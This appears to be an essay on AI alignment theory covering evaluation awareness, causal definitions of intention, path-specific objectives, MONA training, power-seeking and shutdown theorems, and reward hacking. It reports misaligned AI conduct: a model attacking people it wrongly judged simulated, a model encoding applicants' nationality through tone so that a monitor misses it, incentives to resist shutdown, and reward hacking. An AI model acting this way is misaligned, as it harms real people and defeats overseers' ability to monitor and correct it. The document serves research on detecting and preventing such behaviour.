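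XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Claude Mythos 5 in certain tests because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Recognising a test would be harmless if a model behaved the same way whether or not it believed it was being tested, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. But to establish this, testers would have to observe the model when it is convinced that nobody is testing it, and they have fewer opportunities to do so the more often it suspects a test.

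Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which might seem to excuse it. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, its answer was that an attack would harm real people.

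## Instrumental goals: a causal definition and proofs that one is absent

Proving something about a system's instrumental goals can be easier than discovering its final goal. The coffee robot's makers can show that it has no reason to disable its off-switch by showing that doing so wouldn't help it get anything it values, even if they don't know how much it values punctuality or hot milk. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Imperial College London have developed a way to make such arguments with diagrams of cause and effect.

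### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximise. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly influence the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the source node's value when it chooses.

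The coffee robot needs four nodes:

- **P** (chance): whether somebody presses the switch before nine
- **D** (decision): whether the robot disables the switch or leaves it alone
- **S** (chance): whether the robot stays on until nine
- **U** (utility): 1 if the coffee arrives on time, 0 otherwise

The arrows are P → S, D → S, S → U and D → U. The arrow D → U is there because disabling the switch takes time, which may make the coffee late.

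The diagram shows what can influence what, but not how strongly. It becomes a structural causal influence model when we add a formula for each node except the decision, and probabilities for everything left to chance. A "setting" is one complete outcome of everything left to chance, such as a morning on which somebody presses the switch. With the numbers used earlier, the robot's expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables the switch.

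### Intended outcomes and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses these models to define what an agent intends. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Suppose the robot disables its switch. If leaving the switch alone were also guaranteed to keep the robot on, the coffee would always arrive on time, and that choice would score 1, more than the 0.98 for disabling the switch. So the robot disables the switch in order to stay on. The same test identifies the other steps in its plan as instrumental goals, such as fetching the beans and operating the espresso machine.

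The test also separates means from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended the payout, because he wouldn't have set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still have set it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intention. The law also recognizes indirect intention, which covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of the passengers when somebody blows up a plane for the insurance. A proof that an AI system does not directly intend harm therefore doesn't rule out harm that it foresees.

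Intentions also depend on beliefs. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because in Louis's model of the world the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

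The formal definition has to handle agents with several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax bill, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Write EU(π) for the expected utility of policy π. An agent following π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting *e* if there is an alternative policy π̂, a set of variables **Y** that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in **Y** (including *e*, in the case of O), such that

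EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with each variable in **Y** held, in its chosen settings, at the value π would give it)

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would do. For the robot, the inequality is 0.98 ≤ 1.

Requiring the smallest choice excludes side effects. The inequality stays true if Alice's car is added to Bob's payout, but the car is left out because the inequality was already true without it. The requirement also means that the robot intentionally stays on only on mornings when somebody presses the switch, since on other mornings it would have stayed on anyway. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could count an agent as intending an outcome it had no power over. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, the agent's decision must have actually caused every outcome it intended, in the agent's own model.

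### The path criterion

Theorists can also ask what an optimal agent would gain by controlling a variable, whatever a particular agent has done. Imagine that the agent could choose its decision twice, once for its effect on a variable X and once for its effect on everything else. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on X as a case where this freedom would make a difference. For every optimal policy π*, there must be some decision *d* such that

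EU(π*) ≠ EU(π*, with X as it would be if the agent had chosen *d*).

The coffee robot's best policy is to disable the switch, which gives an expected utility of 0.98. If the robot spent the time disabling the switch but S behaved as if the robot had left the switch alone, its expected utility would be 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. The two numbers differ, so the robot has a control incentive on S.

An agent has an incentive on a variable but intends a particular value of that variable. For example, a robot surgeon operating on a patient who would otherwise certainly die has a control incentive on whether the patient survives. Under the definition of intention, the robot also intended the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

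An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on X, or intend an outcome of X, only if the causal graph has a directed path from its decision through X to its utility. In an example from *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass, but he has no instrumental control incentive on the weather because no directed path leads to it from his decision.

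If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value in a given setting whatever the agent does, so holding X at the value it has under π changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, then changing X cannot change the utility. In both cases the two sides of Everitt and colleagues' condition are equal, so there is no incentive. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the inequality would still hold without X in the set **Y**, so the agent did not intend any outcome of X.

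This argument doesn't depend on the probabilities or on how much the agent values anything. It covers every agent whose decisions and utility fit the arrows, including one that wants the coffee to be late. In that sense, a proof of absence needs less information than a full account of the final goal, but it still needs a list of everything that directly affects the agent's utility. If the makers cannot rule out that the robot values being switched on for its own sake, they also have to draw an arrow from being switched on to the robot's utility.

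A path through X shows only that the agent might intend an outcome of X. Ward and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers makes the agent do so, but the actual numbers may be different. If disabling the switch made the coffee late half the time, the diagram would be the same, but the robot would leave the switch alone. The path criterion can therefore only rule instrumental goals out, and it doesn't measure how strong the remaining incentives are. The theorems about power-seeking are meant to establish which instrumental goals most final goals do support.

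### Removing an arrow by design

Because D → S → U is a path, the coffee robot's makers can't use the criterion to rule out a goal of staying on. They could remove the path by changing the robot's objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring an action only by the effects that travel along approved paths. The makers would calculate the robot's score using the value S would have had if the robot had left the switch alone. This removes the arrow D → S from the calculation.

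| The robot's action | Score with D → S | Score without D → S |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disables the switch | 0.98 | 0.882 |

Disabling the switch now costs time and brings no benefit, so a robot that maximises the new score leaves it alone. No path leads from the decision through S to the utility, so the proof applies. The actual robot can still disable its switch, because the arrow has gone only from its objective. (Designs proved to accept shutdown have to deal with further ways of interfering with it.)

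The paper illustrates the method with an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person blocks it, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person stays put takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent notices and takes the short way.

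A penalty for pushing people would work just as well here. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt are concerned with variables for which nobody can write down the right penalty, such as users' political opinions. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may get more of them by making its users' tastes more predictable. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original preferences, which its recommendations can't alter.

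In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt draw on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman's response to the recommender proposal, to point out that a system may systematically influence a variable that it has no incentive to control. For example, the articles that best suit a user's present views may also radicalise the user. Similarly, if the quickest way to the kettle crosses the cable to the off-switch, the redesigned robot has no incentive to go round it.

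Removing an incentive is therefore enough for safety only if the system's unmotivated behaviour is harmless, and the paper offers no general way to prove that. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the effect that travels only along the approved paths, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions to calculate it.

### Whether the diagram fits the agent

Every missing arrow is a claim that one thing cannot directly influence another. Suppose the makers lock the switch in a cupboard and delete D → S from the diagram of the kitchen. If the robot can talk, it may persuade its owner to leave the cupboard shut. Its decision then influences whether anybody presses the switch, which restores the path through the switch to the robot's utility.

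A correct diagram of the kitchen may not match what the robot believes. If the robot wrongly thinks that unplugging the toaster prevents a shutdown, it will unplug the toaster for that purpose, even though the correct diagram has no such path. A proof about an agent's intentions therefore needs the diagram in the agent's own world model. This is hard to obtain because an agent's behaviour in one environment may fit several world models, as in the example of the two medical AIs with identical records.

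Ward and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function. Experimenters guarantee an outcome and conclude that the agent intended it if the agent then changes its policy. This matches the original definition if the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. Without those conditions, the test will attribute intentions to an easily distracted agent that lacks them and miss the intentions of an agent that acts out of habit. Bellot and colleagues' theorem suggests a further problem. An observer is more likely to be able to rule out some reactions to an intervention if the resulting situation was common in training, and a situation in which nobody will ever switch the system off is unlikely to have been common.

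The language model that fetched a useless key shows how the assumptions can fail. With the door gone, no path in the diagram led from having the key to reaching the goal square, so the criterion proves that an agent that cared only about reaching the square would not have intended to get the key. Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes collected it anyway. The theorem still holds, but the diagram may not have matched the model's goals or beliefs.

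*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection to attributing intentions with such models. Researchers who agree on what cheese is and have a working concept of intention must still decide what counts as wanting cheese. A system's makers can partly avoid this problem by fixing the variables in advance, but the proof then covers only those variables, so a robot proved not to aim at disabling its switch might still aim at hiding the switch.

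### Experiments on game players and language models

Ward and colleagues applied their test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end. Getting the coin was evidently not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient reason (Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes). An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it had intended to get the coin.

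They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards "monkey" and changed its approach once the user had said it, as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

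A third case is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the added sentence may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed more than whether the user could make C-4, the outcome it was meant to guarantee.

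*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into multiple-choice questions. In one, the user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their boss. A model counts as intending an unethical means if it suggests spreading rumours about the boss in this situation but suggests something harmless when other jobs are available. None of the GPT, Claude and Llama models tested showed this pattern consistently.

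That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because two of the Llama models usually chose the unethical option in both versions of a question. Because their choice didn't change between versions, the test did not count it as intending an unethical means, and one of the two was scored the least likely of all the models to intend one. The models are also at least two years old, GPT-4 generated the questions, and picking an answer from a list is a poor proxy for acting in the world.

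### Removing the path from training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path criterion to the training of language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a system can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* instead trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. Later states and rewards then have no path to what the system maximises when it chooses that action. *MONA* proves from the diagram that the system has no control incentive on them, whereas a system trained in the ordinary way has one on all of them.

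In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to omit the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant as having very little debt for her income, and an otherwise identical English applicant as having hardly any money left to spend. The monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

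The proof depends on how the overseer's approval is produced. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. This restored a path from the rewritten application through the decision to the reward, and the model went back to encoding nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines more generally how MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

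Even when approval ignores outcomes, the system has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a "character", the model may carry out multi-step schemes that its training did not encourage.

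## Theorems on which instrumental goals most final goals share

The path criterion can show that an agent has no reason to pursue something, but it requires a diagram that includes everything the agent values. For many systems nobody can draw this diagram, because the final goal is unknown. Several researchers have therefore asked what follows about an agent's instrumental goals if they assume almost nothing about its final goal.

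Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is informal. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it conflates a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals with a claim about what they are likely to pursue. Theorems now support versions of both claims, but they concern mathematical models of agents and make different assumptions about the agents' goals and surroundings.

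### Taking resources from places the agent does not value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model to test a common objection to Bostrom, that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. The model's universe consists of regions. At each time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it puts on the final state of each region, and it always finds the best possible strategy.

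Their main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Every optimal strategy includes gathering resources there if the actions yield at least as many resources as they use at each step, and if the resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. The proof is that an agent that leaves the region alone gets a worse result elsewhere and gains nothing in return, since it doesn't value anything in the region.

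For example, suppose the coffee robot values only cups of coffee and has ten units of energy, each enough for one cup. Felling the apple tree in the garden takes one unit of energy and returns five, and the garden offers no other energy. The robot can make ten cups if it leaves the tree standing and fourteen if it fells it, so it fells it. If it also valued the tree as much as three cups, it would still fell it, and only a value of four cups or more could save the tree. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove this more general version, in which the agent cares about the region and the gain has to exceed that concern.

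They also describe a toy universe in which each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible. It can permanently destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If it is indifferent to one region, and there are enough zeros to fix elsewhere, it destroys all the digits in that region or all but one. If it values the region, it turns the digits there into ones or destroys them, leaving at most one zero. In both cases, the agent does not preserve the region's original pattern.

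The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that taking resources gains an agent more than it uses up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this would hold on Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. In their model, an agent trades with the inhabitants of a region only as long as trade brings in more resources than force would. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent does any damage. If picking a tree's apples yielded as much energy as felling the tree, a robot that only picked apples would satisfy the theorem. The model also assumes a perfect optimiser that stands outside the universe it acts on, so it is awkward to use for studying self-preservation.

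### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the regions and resources. They used the kind of model in which Skalse and colleagues studied reward functions, with finitely many states and a discount factor γ, but made each reward depend only on the current state. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

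Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could get starting from state *s*, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. More options give more power because the agent can pick the best of them.

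These figures depend on which reward functions are likely. If the agent is certain to have a goal that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. To get general results without assuming which reward functions are likely, Turner and colleagues use symmetry. They group each reward function with all those made by reassigning its rewards among the states. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions, by their definition, if in every such group at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. They apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions.

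### One shutdown state and three alternatives

Suppose the coffee robot must settle permanently into one of four end states: switched off, standing by the kettle, sweeping the floor or guarding the beans. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the reward of the end state matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one. The probability that the best end state is something other than shutdown is therefore 3/4. With ninety-nine alternatives to shutdown, it would be 99/100.

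Suppose the robot's goal gives a reward of 10 for being switched off, 6 for the kettle, 3 for the floor and 0 for the beans. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four end states. Six put the 10 on shutdown and eighteen put it on another state, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the goals in this family. This robot still switches itself off every time, because its own goal rewards shutdown most. The tendency to stay on describes the family of goals and doesn't affect what a robot with a known goal will do.

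Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximise average reward. If an agent could remain for ever in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. This holds for shutdown, but also for standing for ever on one particular floor tile. Shutdown differs in that the robot can't leave it, so a robot for which it is optimal to end up elsewhere must never enter it.

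It is not true by definition that optimal agents tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. For random rewards, the second action is optimal two times in three, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour. They also do not claim to have proved anything about real AI, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

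### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely find the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. Their result covers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a utility function, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable away from shutdown if, whenever a setting leads to shutdown, swapping some of its values gives a setting that leads elsewhere. If *n* different swaps work and never produce the same setting twice, then in every family at least *n* times as many settings favour the alternatives as favour shutdown. The coffee robot's makers can swap the reward for shutdown with any of three others, so *n* is 3, and at least three quarters of the family does not favour shutdown.

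The running example is a simplified version of Pac-Man with three endings: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. The table shows how many of these assignments make survival more likely than death, equally likely or less likely.

| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Equal | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
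| Takes the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Usually takes the highest, with random mistakes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random among all three endings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every agent except the last is retargetable. The agent that picks among all three endings at random survives two times in three without wanting anything. The theorem is only about where agents end up, not why, so this agent belongs to the class that "tends to seek power" even though it has no instrumental goals under the causal definition.

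Whether the theorem applies can depend on how capable the learning algorithm is. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the reward could not retarget it to later rooms. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more of the game, and changing the reward can send it to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, since people want methods that can teach a system many different tasks. They accept that their results need not be worrying if an AI's goals match human interests, or if a change of setting alters only its immediate actions, not the outcomes it brings about.

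### Goals that fit the training record

A fair objection is that developers train an AI system, which rules out many goals, rather than picking its goal from a family of permutations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only training-compatible goals, meaning those for which everything the trained agent does in the states it visited during training is optimal. For the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were training-compatible.

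Suppose the agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and it can choose between shutdown and carrying on. Training doesn't constrain the rewards in these new states, so swapping the rewards of any two gives another training-compatible goal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must therefore be higher than the reward for each of those states, and swapping it with any one of theirs makes the agent avoid shutdown. If there are *n* states to which the agent can return often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

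This comes closer to a prediction about a trained system, but Krakovna and Kramar state that they assume the agent learns a goal, training selects that goal at random from those compatible with the training, the agent cares a great deal about the distant future, and no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent penalized for every further moment would have good reason to shut down at once.

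The new situation must also be completely cut off from the training states, and shutdown must never have occurred in training. Training on shutdown would constrain its reward, so the free swapping that the proof relies on might no longer be possible. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random from the compatible ones is even harder to defend, because training methods may strongly favour some of them.

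### Comparing positions by power

Tarsney, a philosopher, wanted a result that didn't depend on rewards accumulating step by step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he considers an agent that makes a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and assigns a utility to each final outcome. Roughly, the agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries over outcomes from the first.

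He represents ignorance of the final goal by a random agent that maximises expected utility. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely than not to do so, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Which kind of convergence holds depends on what "larger" means.

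| A gives more power than B if … | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A allows every lottery that B allows, and others | Strict |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, so A allows a small shift from any of them in any direction | Absolute |
| A allows every lottery that B allows, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak only |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

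Survival fits the first row if we idealise slightly and assume that a robot that does nothing faces the same lottery as one that is off. A robot that is on can choose to do nothing, so staying on gives it every lottery that shutdown does and usually more. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and in those cases the four definitions may all fail to apply. Tarsney proves that no better definition could cover every case. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and two devices. The first device lets its owner rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets its owner raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three of the outcomes perfect and one disastrous should choose the first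 device, for an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having should choose the second, for an expected utility of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

A population made up almost entirely of easy-to-please agents, or almost entirely of hard-to-please ones, satisfies all of Tarsney's conditions, whichever outcomes the agents like. So an observer could not use any ranking of the two devices by power to predict which one random agents will choose in general. The observer would have to know at least whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

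An important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its final goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of getting that much power than about one that has to live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires giving something up.

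### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that the thesis is easy to prove only because "power" is easily defined in a way that makes the thesis trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is bound to be useful. Tarsney replies that his own definitions don't mention the agent's particular ends, and that his results have consequences beyond a ranking. When one position is more powerful in the sense of the table's second row, any random agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how large a risk the agent would take or what would be at stake.

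According to Thorstad, Gallow does find that very capable agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower humanity. With fewer people to deal with, an agent might have fewer options. Thorstad himself adds a third claim to the two in Bostrom's thesis:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
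- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, which the case for AI catastrophe depends on.

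One of his complaints is that Turner and colleagues proved a result about avoiding shutdown, while the claim at issue is about disempowering people. An agent might avoid shutdown in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues had themselves only conjectured that the result extends to disempowering people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem covers part of the gap, since it is about taking resources, but it requires a perfect optimiser that cares too little about a region to leave its resources alone. Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all defer to whoever spoke up, each of them has complete power over the toppings. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer.

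Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment in which a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state. Agents can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and they do nothing there but something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so we could make agents safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

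The coffee robot example has the same problem. If "switched off" is split into nine states that differ only in the colour of a light, and each counts as a separate end state with its own random reward, the chance that the robot prefers one of them to all three alternatives rises from 1/4 to 3/4. A defender of the theorems can insist on counting only differences that the agent might care about, but deciding which those are requires some knowledge of the agent's goals.

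His last objection is that permutations have no influence on behaviour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers on paper doesn't show that he might easily have become a robber. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some members of a family may be more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a better answer because it keeps only goals that fit the training record, but they have to treat those goals as equally likely.

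Thorstad's argument that capable systems will learn good values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it, as the attacks by Claude Mythos 5 illustrate. Tarsney makes the more modest argument that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be plenty to worry about. His theorems do not establish that probability, because they do not cover how real training distributes goals.

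### What a guarantee still has to assume

Nobody can prove that a sufficiently capable agent will accept shutdown whatever its final goal, because even the four-state kitchen contains goals for which it won't. One counterexample would be enough to rule out such a guarantee, but the theorems also show that counterexamples are common. For every goal that makes the coffee robot switch itself off, there are three rearrangements that don't. A guarantee about an agent's means must therefore assume something about its final goal or about how its actions can affect what it values.

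These theorems are much less useful for predicting what a particular trained system will do. If the robot's makers are 97 per cent sure that its goal ranks shutdown first, and otherwise know only that all four end states are equally likely to come first, the probability that it resists being switched off is 0.03 × 0.75, or about one in 44. The 0.75 comes from the symmetry argument. The answer depends mostly on the 97 per cent, which has to come from evidence about how the makers built and trained this robot.

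## Whether training on an objective guarantees the goal that is learned

Evidence about how developers built a system usually starts with the objective they trained it on. An almost perfect score on a carefully written objective doesn't guarantee that the coffee robot has the goal its makers intended. The written objective may differ from what they intended, a problem researchers call misspecification or outer misalignment. Even if the objective is exactly right, training on it may produce a robot that pursues something else, which researchers call inner misalignment.

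### Proxies that are safe to optimise

A proxy is an objective that stands in for the one people really care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise one. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward function, and J̃(π) for its expected total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

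J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

Otherwise they are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy score never lowers the true one.

For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms and at worst leaves out the kitchen, so its true value is never lower. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Small changes in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, which is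 now worth more.

The robot in these examples either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is no longer safe. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

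Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions, however actions change the state.

The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is the number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. We can therefore picture each policy as a point on a map and each reward function as a flat slope over it. If two slopes tilt in different directions, some direction is uphill on one and downhill on the other, and a small step that way leads to a policy with a higher proxy score and a lower true value. The proof works for any set of policies that leaves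 room for a small step in every direction, so the theorem also covers the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. Even with that correction, the theorem is of little practical help, because the proof finds the proxy by gradually changing the true reward function until two policies tie, and someone who has the true reward function has little need for a proxy.

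Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference in value is tiny or training would never find them. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing proxy would give that policy a low score. The theorem rules out a guarantee that developers could optimise a proxy as hard as they liked without checking the results, but not weaker guarantees that tolerate small errors or limit the optimisation.

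*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. In some experiments, the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then collapses, and nobody knows how to locate the turning point in advance. This is a good reason for caution, but it also makes it hard to know where to set the limit.

World models have a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. If policies may vary with time, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Restricting policies to a finite set helps less than it does for proxies, because the conditions that ensure a safe proxy do not ensure a safe world model. But the paper shows that planning is safe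 within a limited horizon under a more tolerant definition.

### The cost of agreeing on what to write

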